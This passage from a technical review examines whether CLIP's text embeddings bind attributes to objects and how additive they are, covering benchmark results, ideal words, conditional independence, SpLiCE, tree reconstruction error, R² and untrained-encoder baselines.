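Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with rules for combining word vectors of the kind that Mitchell and Lapata compared. They kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed and trained the word vectors (or, for adjectives in one model, matrices) to match them. Then they tested the models on combinations of colour and shape that were absent from training:

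| Text model | One object, new combinations | Two objects, training combinations | Two objects, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.3% |
| Addition | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% |
| Multiplication | 5.4% | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| Circular convolution | 4.1% | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Adjectives as matrices | 0.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Roles and fillers | 80.6% | 25.2% | 20.4% |

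The roles-and-fillers model attaches each word to a grammatical role by circular convolution and adds the results, so it behaves much like addition. Both models worked on new single objects but stayed near chance when there were two objects. The matrix model can in principle represent which colour belongs to which shape. It fitted the training pictures almost perfectly but was almost always wrong on new ones.

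The choice of combinations explains much of this collapse. In the training pictures, cubes were always blue, grey or yellow, and cylinders were always purple, red or cyan. A model could therefore learn that "blue cube" is often a correct label and "red cube" never is, without working out which object in the picture is blue. The new pictures reversed the colours, so a typical one had a red cube and a blue cylinder. The swapped labels, "blue cube" and "red cylinder", had both been correct in training, and a model that had memorised the training labels would choose them and score close to zero. The results therefore show that these models did not learn a general rule for binding from this training set, but they don't rule out that a matrix model could represent one.

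A final set of pictures tested relations, such as whether a cube was behind a cylinder or in front of it. Here too, none of the models did better than about chance on combinations they had not seen.

### Larger models and newer encoders

The 17 models in the SugarCrepe comparison have between 102 million and 2.5 billion parameters. They come from OpenAI and from LAION and DataComp, two projects that trained CLIP models on openly available data. "Objects swapped" covers captions in which two things trade places. For example, a cat resting on a laptop next to a person becomes a cat resting on a person next to a laptop.

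| Model | Parameters | Training pairs | Object replaced | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 400 million | 90.9% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 400 million | 94.1% | 60.2% | 62.3% |
| OpenAI RN50x64 | 623 million | 400 million | 94.5% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 13 billion | 95.5% | 65.0% | 66.8% |
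| LAION ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 2 billion | 96.5% | 67.5% | 73.1% |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | 2.5 billion | 2 billion | 96.7% | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Humans | | | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Among OpenAI's models, size made no clear difference to swaps. The smallest, a ResNet-50 with 102 million parameters, scored 68.5% on swapped attributes, higher than the largest. More training data seems to have helped somewhat, since the DataComp ViT-L/14 beat OpenAI's model of the same size on both kinds of swap. The best attribute score in the table is still 25 points below the human score. On swapped objects, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size, but there are only 246 such items, so a difference of five points is only 13 items.

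As CLIP models were scaled up, they got better at recognizing concepts much earlier than at matching attributes to objects. A DataComp model trained on 13 million image-text pairs scored 57% when an object was replaced and 50% when attributes were swapped. A model with the same architecture trained on 128 million pairs scored 77% on replaced objects but only 57% on swapped attributes. Hsieh and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on SugarCrepe, including the swaps. But a model can be close to human accuracy on replaced objects and still get a quarter or more of the swaps wrong.

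In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with models trained in other ways. CoCa also learns to write captions, BLIP learns partly from machine-written captions, and SigLIP uses the sigmoid loss. Two of their tests concern attributes: CLEVR-bind, which uses simple synthetic shapes, and the attribute part of ARO.

| Model | CLEVR-bind | ARO attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.2% | 61.3% |
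| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2% | 61.8% |
| CoCa | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| BLIP | 11.1% | 59.4% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 48.4% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 50.0% |

None of the alternatives did better than CLIP on either test. SigLIP's 13.3% suggests that it consistently prefers wrong labels, as with the brown cubes, so the score isn't good evidence that SigLIP has less information about binding than CLIP. BLIP's 59.4% is far below the 88% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported for it on the same part of ARO. The results may differ because BLIP can compare a picture and a caption in two ways, through separate embeddings, as CLIP does, or with a component that processes them together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used a BLIP fine-tuned on COCO.

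Song and colleagues made the most recent measurements of the original CLIP, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution. It scored 61.6% on ARO's attribute tests and 53.8% on its relation tests. The relation score may be lower than the earlier 59% because of how it was averaged. If every case counts equally, the many left-right cases pull the average towards 50%. On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, the model scored 62.3%, the same as the standard ViT-L/14.

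They also tested CLIP on What'sUp, a test of spatial arrangement with pairs of pictures that show the same objects arranged differently. CLIP chose the right caption for 27.7% of the individual pictures, where chance is 25%. It chose correctly for both pictures in only four of 410 pairs, or 1%, where independent guesses would succeed on about 6%. These results are close to those of a model that always gives both pictures in a pair the same answer, which could get a quarter of the pictures right but never a whole pair.

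SigLIP 2 needs separate testing, since its reported gains in classification and retrieval are little evidence about binding.

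## Can a CLIP text embedding be written as a sum of attribute and object vectors?

A CLIP text embedding can be written approximately as a sum of attribute and object vectors if the caption attaches one attribute to one object. For example, the embedding of "a photo of a red car" is close to the sum of the average embedding of captions of this kind, a vector for "red" and a vector for "car". The "red" and "car" vectors are computed from the embeddings of many attribute-object combinations and are not the same as CLIP's embeddings of the words "red" and "car".

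Additive structure is less expected in CLIP than in word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. In CLIP's text transformer, every word can change how the others contribute to the output. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) worked out when the outputs still form sums, and tested the idea on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model.

### When a set of embeddings is additive

Take a set of captions that contains every combination of values of $k$ factors. With the colours red and blue and the shapes cube and sphere, there are four captions. Write a combination as $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$ and its embedding as $u_z$. The set is additive if there is one vector for each factor value such that

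$$
u_z=u_{z_1}+\dots+u_{z_k}
$$

for every combination. Trager and colleagues call such a set "decomposable" in one version of the paper and "linearly factored" in another. Additivity is a property of the whole set, since anyone can split a single embedding into two vectors. What makes the definition demanding is that the same vector for red has to work in both "red cube" and "red sphere".

There is a way to check this without finding the vectors first. In an additive set, the difference between two embeddings does not depend on the factor values they share, because those vectors cancel:

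$$
u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}=u_{\text{red sphere}}-u_{\text{blue sphere}}.
$$

Conversely, if all such differences agree, the set is additive. The four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram, as in the word2vec analogies. Trager and colleagues embedded six prompts like "a photo of a red car", combining red, blue or pink with car or house. Projected into three dimensions, the embeddings formed a prism with roughly parallel edges. They saw a similar shape for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which have no words in common.

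An additive set also occupies few dimensions. If factor $i$ has $n_i$ values, the embeddings span at most

$$
1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_i-1)
$$

dimensions. For two colours and two shapes the limit is three. For 115 adjectives and 245 objects it is 359, although there are 28,175 combinations. Vectors chosen at random would almost never fit within such a limit when the space has more dimensions than that.

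### Computing the ideal words

The vectors in the definition are not unique. Adding any vector to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves all four sums unchanged, so a colour vector has no meaning by itself. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by separating out the mean $u_0$ of all the embeddings and requiring the vectors of each factor to sum to zero:

$$
u_z=u_0+u_{z_1}+\dots+u_{z_k},\qquad \sum_{z_i}u_{z_i}=0\ \text{ for each factor } i.
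$$

An additive set has exactly one decomposition of this form. They call its factor vectors "ideal words".

Real embeddings are not exactly additive, so the task is to find the additive set nearest to them, meaning the one with the smallest total squared distance. Setting the derivative of that total with respect to the vector for red to zero gives

$$
\sum_{s}\left(u_{\text{red},s}-u_0-u_{\text{red}}-u_s\right)=0,
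$$

where $s$ runs over the shapes. The shape vectors sum to zero, so they drop out, and

$$
u_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{shapes}}}\sum_{s}u_{\text{red},s}-u_0 .
$$

The ideal word for red is therefore the average embedding of all the red things minus the overall mean. Computing it requires no training. A caption's interaction term is what remains of its embedding after subtracting the mean and its ideal words.

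To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has five coordinates: a constant, one for colour, one for shape, and two for the pairing of colour with shape. Text embeddings use only the first pairing coordinate, and the second is for images. For simplicity, the vectors do not have length one.

| Caption | Embedding | Mean plus ideal words | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0) |
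| blue cube | (1, −1, 1, −0.3, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −0.3, 0) |
| red sphere | (1, 1, −1, −0.3, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −0.3, 0) |
| blue sphere | (1, −1, −1, 0.3, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0) |

The mean of the four embeddings is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The two red captions average to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the ideal word for red is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for blue is (0, −1, 0, 0, 0). The same calculation gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for cube and (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) for sphere. The set fails the difference test slightly, because going from blue to red adds (0, 2, 0, 0.6, 0) to a cube and (0, 2, 0, −0.6, 0) to a sphere.

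The red and blue vectors are exact opposites here because red and blue are the only two colours in the set. Adding green would change all the colour vectors. An ideal word describes a value relative to the alternatives, and it depends on which captions were averaged.

### Why an ideal word is not the embedding of the word

A simpler way to approximate the embedding of "image of a red car" is to average the embeddings of "image of a red object" and "image of a car". Trager and colleagues compared this method with ideal words on the labels of two image collections, MIT-States, which pairs adjectives with objects, and UT Zappos, which pairs types of shoe with attributes. On MIT-States, the average squared distance from the true caption embeddings was 0.43 for the averaged embeddings and 0.23 for the ideal words. On UT Zappos, the distances were 0.51 and 0.16. Some of the ideal words' fit comes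 from the repeated wording of the captions, since even an untrained encoder gives roughly additive embeddings for them.

The sum of two real words' embeddings can appear to match the embedding of a caption containing both words better than it does. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) put 5,000 pairs of words in captions such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" and compared each caption's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 across three CLIP models. It was 0.85 and 0.93 for two SigLIP 2 models and 0.79 for the language model BERT. They conclude that CLIP's text encoder behaves much like a bag of words.

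However, the two single-word captions were already similar to each other, with average cosines between 0.61 and 0.75 in the CLIP and SigLIP 2 models. Two unit vectors with a cosine of $c$ each have a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with their sum, which is between 0.90 and 0.94 here. So the caption with both words was hardly closer to the sum than either single-word caption, and in some models it was further away. Much of the similarity probably comes from what all the captions share, which the ideal-word method subtracts as the mean.

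Averaging over objects can remove a meaning that a word has with only one of them. When Trager and colleagues gave "a photo of a green house" to Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from the output of a text encoder, the word "house" influenced the meaning of "green" in the image. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and generated an image from the sum of the mean and the ideal words for "green" and "house". In this image "green" meant the colour, because that is what it means with most objects. When they computed the ideal word for "green" from houses alone and scaled it up, the image looked more like a greenhouse.

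Ideal words for colours from one set of captions also worked with ideal words for objects from a separate set, after some adjustment of their weights. Adding a third factor for the setting worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano". These pictures are illustrations and don't measure how additive the embeddings are. Stable Diffusion also uses a vector for every token of the caption, whereas CLIP compares a single vector for the whole caption. Trager and colleagues did measure the effect of idioms on the embeddings, and found that sets of captions with phrases such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" were further from additive than similar sets with ordinary phrases.

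### Additive embeddings and conditional independence

CLIP's loss turns dot products into probabilities, and this gives additivity a second meaning. Let $v$ be the embedding of an image. Among the captions in the set, the model gives the caption with attribute $a$ and object $o$ a probability proportional to $e^{u_{a,o}\cdot v}$, if the temperature is absorbed into the vectors. If the embeddings are additive, then

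$$
e^{u_{a,o}\cdot v}=e^{u_0\cdot v}\,e^{u_a\cdot v}\,e^{u_o\cdot v},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
p(a,o\mid v)=p(a\mid v)\,p(o\mid v).
$$

The model then treats attribute and object as independent given the image. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "cube" 0.8, it must give "red cube" 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

For the converse, suppose that the probabilities factorise in this way for every image. Then $p(a,o\mid v)\,p(a',o'\mid v)=p(a',o\mid v)\,p(a,o'\mid v)$ for any two attributes and any two objects. Taking logarithms gives

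$$
\left(u_{a,o}-u_{a',o}-u_{a,o'}+u_{a',o'}\right)\cdot v=0 .
$$

If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them. The bracket is therefore zero, so the text embeddings pass the difference test and are additive. Trager and colleagues prove this for any number of factors.

Without the spanning condition, the probabilities could factorise even when the text embeddings are not additive. In the invented example, the bracket is (0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0). If every image embedding had a 0 in the fourth coordinate, its dot product with the bracket would be zero, and the probabilities would factorise. The text embeddings would still encode which colour goes with which shape, but this would never affect a score.

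Independence given the image is a reasonable assumption for a picture of one object. Bananas are usually yellow, but once a picture shows a green one, a model can judge the colour and the fruit separately. The assumption fails for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. A good model choosing among the four captions in the table would give "red cube" and "blue sphere" a probability of 0.5 each. Red, blue, cube and sphere would then each have a probability of 0.5, so independence would give each of the four captions 0.25, including the two wrong ones.

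Exact independence is a strong requirement, so Trager and colleagues also consider weaker ones. If, for a given image, the same colour scores highest whichever shape the caption names, and the same shape scores highest whichever colour it names, then replacing the embeddings with their additive approximations leaves the predicted caption unchanged. This is because a colour that scores highest with every shape also scores highest on average, and scoring colours by their ideal words ranks them by this average.

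In the invented example, suppose an image embedding has the value $c$ for colour, $s$ for shape and $t$ in the fourth coordinate. The red caption's score minus the blue caption's is $2c+0.6t$ if both captions name a cube and $2c-0.6t$ if both name a sphere. The same colour scores higher in both cases if $|c| > 0.3|t|$, and the same shape scores higher for both colours if $|s| > 0.3|t|$. The interaction term can therefore change the prediction only if the image gives nearly balanced evidence about colour or about shape, as a picture with two objects might.

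Text embeddings must be additive if, for images in every direction of the embedding space, the ranking of each factor's values never depends on the other factors. CLIP's image embeddings don't cover every direction, since they occupy only a narrow cone, so this result makes additive structure more plausible but does not prove that CLIP has it.

### Using ideal words in place of captions

If the interaction terms helped CLIP match images to captions, removing them should lower its accuracy. Trager and colleagues tested this on 12,995 images from MIT-States and 2,914 from UT Zappos. The usual method compares each image with a caption for every adjective-object pair, such as "an image of a [adjective] [object]". The ideal-word method chooses the best adjective and the best object separately, so it uses 360 vectors on MIT-States instead of 28,175.

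| Collection | What had to be right | Pair captions | Real words | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Attribute and object | 7.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| MIT-States | Attribute | 16.2% | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| MIT-States | Object | 47.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Attribute and object | 12.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| UT Zappos | Attribute | 17.1% | 10.3% | 19.2% |
| UT Zappos | Object | 55.7% | 51.0% | 55.3% |

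On MIT-States, accuracy rose on all three measures, possibly because averaging removes accidental high scores among the 28,175 captions, many of which describe odd combinations that never occur in the test images. On UT Zappos, ideal words got more attributes right but fewer complete pairs, so the interaction terms seem to contain useful information there. Ideal words reduce the number of vectors needed only for classification, because computing them still requires the embeddings of all the pairs.

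Averaging can also remove an unwanted association. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from dark hair. CLIP's accuracy differed between men and women, and a caption about blond hair may be associated with one gender even if it doesn't mention gender. Trager and colleagues put each of six sentences, three for each gender, before the caption (for example, "A photo of a man") and averaged the six embeddings. They compared the result with two versions of an earlier method by Chuang and colleagues. Both versions project the unwanted association out of the embeddings, and the stronger one also calibrates them. "Worst group" is a method's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and unwanted attribute. In Waterbirds, the unwanted attribute is whether the background behind the bird is land or water.

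| Method | CelebA worst group | CelebA average | CelebA gap | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 72.8 | 87.6 | 14.9 | 45.3 | 84.4 | 39.1 |
| Projection | 71.1 | 87.0 | 15.9 | 61.4 | 86.4 | 25.0 |
| Projection, calibrated | 76.1 | 86.2 | 10.1 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 15.7 |
| Ideal words | 83.9 | 85.5 | 1.6 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 23.3 |

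Ideal words nearly eliminated the gap on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by about two points, and the calibrated method had the smaller gap on Waterbirds. These results are evidence that the averages are useful, but weaker evidence that the embeddings are additive, because embeddings can be averaged even if they aren't additive.

The experiment on DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs, relies more directly on additivity. The task was to find a picture of a particular garment in a described setting, given five example pictures of the garment. For a shirt, Trager and colleagues took the text embedding of "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the average image embedding of all shirts, and added the average image embedding of the five examples. This assumes that the difference between this shirt and shirts in general is the same in every setting, which is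 the condition checked by the difference test, with garment and setting as the factors.

The score is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 if the right picture comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. The method scored 37.0, compared with 28.4 for PALAVRA, an earlier method that trains a new word for each garment, and 17.6 for the text alone. Without subtracting the average shirt, the method's score fell to 22.1. The test set was small, with 221 images of 50 garments, but the differences are large. The result suggests that a difference between two image embeddings can replace a difference between two text embeddings, even though CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space.

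None of these experiments tests binding. A caption with one adjective and one object has no second adjective or object to swap, and the shopping queries vary one garment in one setting. The experiments support additivity for a single object's attributes, the lower of the two levels that Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh distinguish, but they don't show how the model embeds a caption with two objects.

### SpLiCE

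Computing ideal words requires choosing the factors in advance and embedding every combination. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) start from a single embedding, usually of an image, and look for a few vocabulary entries whose text embeddings add up to it. Their vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large image-text dataset. They left out phrases whose embeddings were very close to the average of their two words' embeddings, since these would add little.

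Let the columns of $C$ be the vocabulary embeddings and $z$ the embedding to explain. SpLiCE subtracts the mean from each, because of the separation between images and texts, and finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$
\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad w\ge 0 .
$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the embedding. The second term is proportional to the sum of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, leaving between 5 and 20 concepts in most of the experiments. No weight can be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. For curly-coated retrievers, the main concepts were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

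SpLiCE adds embeddings of real words and phrases with different weights for each image, while the ideal-word method adds one average for each factor, all with the same weight. SpLiCE needs no grid of combinations, but it can only use what is in its vocabulary. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out that this vocabulary is only in English and leaves out unsafe content that CLIP encodes. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to text embeddings to see which concepts change when training adjusts the prompt.

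With 20 to 35 concepts, SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, which fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on SUN397 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. Bhalla and colleagues also edited the sums by setting the weights for glasses to zero. This lowered zero-shot accuracy on CelebA from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for gender.

The sums were much worse at reproducing the embeddings themselves. By cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the originals than sums over a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to "non-semantic" information in CLIP's embeddings. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 using vectors learned from the embeddings instead. But these vectors don't come with names, and only about 80% of the weights are zero, compared with more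 than 99% in SpLiCE.

The information SpLiCE leaves out could include binding, which zero-shot classification hardly tests. SpLiCE's list of concepts records which colour belongs to which shape only if a phrase such as "red cube" is common enough to be in the vocabulary.

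## How is additive structure measured, and how much would appear without training?

Researchers usually measure additive structure by finding the sums of concept vectors that best fit a set of embeddings, then checking how closely the sums match the embeddings. By this standard, CLIP's text embeddings are largely additive. The sums account for 83% to 84% of the variance among its embeddings of two-object captions. But they also account for 39% to 56% when the text encoder is untrained and has random weights.

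### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure called tree reconstruction error. It requires a known description of each input in terms of its parts, such as (red, cube), or ((red, cube), (blue, sphere)) for two objects. These nested descriptions are the "trees". The researcher chooses a rule for combining vectors and a distance $\delta$. A search then finds one vector for each basic part so that the combined vectors $\hat u_x$ are as close as possible to the real embeddings $u_x$, and the error is the average distance that remains:

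$$
\mathrm{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\delta(u_x,\hat u_x).
$$

The search gives the same sums as the ideal-word method if the rule is addition, the distance is squared Euclidean, and the set contains every combination. In the invented example with coloured shapes, the error is then $0.3^2=0.09$.

The result depends heavily on the rule used to combine the parts. Andreas proves that if every input has its own description, some rule always gives zero error, because the rule could be a table that lists the right embedding for each pair of parts. The rule therefore has to be restricted in advance, and addition is a strict choice. Because addition loses the information about which parts belong together when there are two objects, Andreas used a different rule for such scenes, which multiplies the two vectors by different matrices before adding them.

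A low error can also mean that the embeddings contain very little information. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a "speaker" described two objects to a "listener" in a short code. Codes with lower error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to perform worse overall (0.57). In many of these low-error codes, the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw, which is easy to reconstruct but useless to the listener. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) addresses this problem by dividing the error by the error obtained with randomly assigned attributes.

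### The interaction term and R²

For two colours and two shapes, the interaction term of "red cube" is

$$
\frac{u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}-u_{\text{red sphere}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}}{4}.
$$

This is the difference test for additivity written as a single vector. In the invented example, the first three coordinates cancel and the fourth gives $(0.3+0.3+0.3+0.3)/4=0.3$.

R² compares the size of these terms with the overall spread of the embeddings. If $u_0$ is the mean and $\hat u_z$ the additive approximation of $u_z$, then

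$$
R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\lVert u_z-\hat u_z\rVert^2}{\sum_z\lVert u_z-u_0\rVert^2}.
$$

Each of the four captions differs from the mean by 1 in colour, 1 in shape and 0.3 in the pairing coordinate, up to sign. Its squared distance from the mean is $1+1+0.09=2.09$, of which the additive part accounts for 2, so R² is 2/2.09, or about 0.96. Without the pairing coordinate, R² would be exactly 1, so recording the pairing in the text embeddings lowers it by only about 0.04. A linear probe could still read the pairing coordinate without error, so a high R² does not rule out intact binding.

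A lower R² isn't evidence of binding, because the unexplained variance includes the effects of everything the chosen factors leave out, such as the order in which a caption mentions two objects. R² also weights every direction of the embedding space equally, although the interaction term affects CLIP's scores only if image embeddings vary in the same direction.

Small tables give high values by chance. If the four embeddings were random vectors with no structure at all, an additive fit would still account for two-thirds of their variance on average, because it uses two of the three independent differences among four points. For a table of $n_1$ by $n_2$ random vectors, the expected share is

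$$
\frac{n_1+n_2-2}{n_1n_2-1},
$$

which is 67% for two by two but only 18% for ten by ten.

The high cosines that Zaazou and Thomas measured are hard to interpret because cosine similarity, unlike R², does not subtract the mean. In the invented example, each caption has a cosine of 0.985 with its additive approximation. If the constant coordinate were 10 instead of 1, the cosine would rise to 0.9996, but R² would stay at 0.96.

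### Retrieving a caption from a sum

Another test is whether the reconstructed vector's nearest neighbour is the right item. Uselis and colleagues tried this with captions of the form "a [adjective] [noun] and a [adjective] [noun]". They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of captions that contain it, then added the vectors for two objects. The caption nearest to the sum was the right one 97% of the time with CLIP's text encoder and 42% of the time with an untrained encoder. Guessing would be right once in 160,000 attempts.

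Retrieval depends on how close the competing captions are, so it can succeed even when the fit is poor. If the pairing coordinate in the invented example were 2 instead of 0.3, R² would fall to 2/6, or 0.33. Retrieval would still be perfect, because each additive approximation would still be closest to its own caption.

Additivity can also fail when the average fit is good. Uselis and colleagues edited caption embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. The edited embedding led to the intended caption 99% of the time when the two objects in the original caption had no concept in common, but only 73% of the time when they shared one, as a red cube and a red sphere do. With object vectors taken from single-object captions, the figures were 96% and 10%. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of two similar objects overlap, so it is hard to remove one without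 disturbing the other.

### Disentanglement and new combinations

Disentanglement is related to additivity but distinct from it. *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2024) defines it as assigning separate, independent dimensions of the embedding to different factors, here objects and attributes. Rotating the colour and shape coordinates of the invented example by 45 degrees would mix the two factors in both coordinates and lower any score computed one coordinate at a time, but the embeddings would still form a parallelogram and R² would not change.

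Abbasi and colleagues tested whether disentanglement helps CLIP recognise unfamiliar combinations. They paired 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and had an image generator draw the results. They removed pictures that did not show the intended combination, combinations whose two words occurred together in a caption from several large training collections, and pictures too similar to those in the collections. About 60,000 pictures of 23,000 combinations remained. Models with higher accuracy on these pictures typically had more disentangled text embeddings. Their image embeddings were also more disentangled, though less so than the text embeddings. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from language and is transferred to the image embeddings by contrastive training.

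The correlation does not establish this, because the models differ in training data, size and architecture, any of which could improve both the scores and the accuracy. For example, a model trained on a filtered version of one collection did better than a model trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images. Each picture also shows only one object, so a model only needs to recognise the adjective and the noun separately.

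Other studies disagree about how general the link is. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), image encoders, including CLIP's, were fine-tuned on shapes that each came in only two colours. Encoders with more clearly separate subspaces for shape and colour did better on new pairings. But *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two earlier studies of variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, where disentanglement was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with success on new combinations.

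Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a theoretical argument in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that additivity is necessary under certain conditions. They consider linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of two-valued factors. The classifiers must recognise every factor value in all combinations, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they had. One kind of permitted set contains just over half the combinations, and another changes one factor at a time from a single starting combination. Under these conditions, the embeddings must be additive, and the directions for different factors must be at right angles. They acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation. The theorem concerns recognising single concepts, and they note that a list of concept values does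 not capture how attributes bind to objects. It therefore gives a reason for a good encoder to be additive whether or not the encoder also represents binding.

### The untrained text encoder

The most direct way to measure how much structure comes from training is to repeat the measurement on an encoder with random weights. Uselis and colleagues did this at both levels of their decomposition, from scenes to objects and from objects to concepts. The table gives R² for captions. In each pair, the first value uses one vector per object or concept, and the second uses separate vectors for the first and second positions in the caption.

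| | Scenes from objects | Objects from concepts | Scenes from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Untrained text encoder | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 |

The row for random vectors shows that chance fits are negligible here, so the untrained encoder's scores must come from the captions and the architecture.

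A text transformer starts by replacing each word with a vector from a table and adding a vector for its position. (It may split rare words into several pieces, called tokens.) Before training, the vectors are random, but "red" has the same one in every caption. The attention layers then mix the vectors, with weights that depend on how strongly each position responds to the others. Random initial weights usually give no word much more influence than the rest, so the end-of-caption marker receives something close to an average. If $e_w$ is the vector for word $w$, $n$ the number of words and $A$ the matrix that attention applies, the result for "a photo of a red cube" is roughly

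$$
\text{constant}+\frac{1}{n}Ae_{\text{red}}+\frac{1}{n}Ae_{\text{cube}}.
$$

If the untrained encoder only added up a fixed vector for each word, its embeddings would be exactly additive. Words that all captions share add the same constant to every embedding, and subtracting the mean removes it, so they don't raise R². R² rises because "red" contributes the same vector to "red cube" and "red sphere". Unequal attention weights, the rescaling of vectors between layers and the non-linear layers all disturb the sum, so the untrained encoder is only partly additive. It also has no knowledge of meaning, so its vector for "red" is no more likely to resemble the one for "crimson" than the one for "wooden".

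Training reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 61% to 17% with one vector per concept, and from 44% to 16% with separate vectors for a concept's two possible positions in the caption. Knowing the position therefore helps much more before training than after it, which suggests that CLIP's text embedding depends little on which object a caption mentions first. Strictly, only the model with one vector per concept describes a bag of concepts, because vectors that record a word's position also record which words stood together.

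The gap between CLIP and the untrained encoder is narrower for single objects. With separate vectors for the two places, sums of concepts account for 80% of the variance of the untrained encoder's object vectors and 90% of CLIP's. This baseline makes the earlier finding that CLIP embeds a caption such as "a photo of a red car" almost additively less remarkable. Additivity also holds for longer captions. With three objects, concepts account for 83% of the variance of CLIP's text embeddings and objects for 86%. For images, the corresponding R² values are lower and depend more on position.

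The 16% or 17% that concepts leave unexplained contains information about whole objects. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's text embeddings and trained linear probes on what was left, accuracy fell from 100% to 6% for individual concepts, but only from 100% to 99% for whole objects. Interaction terms would produce this pattern. In the invented example, the remainder is 0.3 for a red cube and −0.3 for a red sphere, so its sign indicates how colour and shape go together, not whether something is red. The untrained encoder also retained some of this information, and a probe recognised the objects in 60% of its embeddings before the subtraction and 26% after.

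### Interactions among several factors

With three or more factors, embeddings can be additive in some respects and not in others. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, split an embedding into one component for every subset of factors. For colour $c$, shape $s$ and material $m$, this gives

$$
u=u_0+u_c+u_s+u_m+u_{cs}+u_{cm}+u_{sm}+u_{csm}.
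$$

The first four terms are the mean and the ideal words. Each later term is the part of the embedding that depends jointly on a group of factors and cannot be expressed through smaller groups. Requiring each of these terms to average to zero over any one of its factors, as the ideal words also do, makes the split unique. The colour-shape term for a red cube is the average embedding of red cubes of all materials, minus the average for red things, minus the average for cubes, plus the overall mean. With only two colours and two shapes, this reduces to the interaction term above. A set of embeddings is additive when every term with two or more factors is zero.

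The decomposition extends the link between additivity and independence to conditional independence. Trager and colleagues prove that, for a given image and material, a model treats the colour and shape in a caption as independent if and only if the two components containing both colour and shape, $u_{cs}$ and $u_{csm}$, have a dot product of zero with the image embedding. If this holds for images whose embeddings span the space, both components must be zero. The embeddings of captions for wooden things then form parallelograms, as do those for metal things, but the sides of one set need not be parallel to those of the other.

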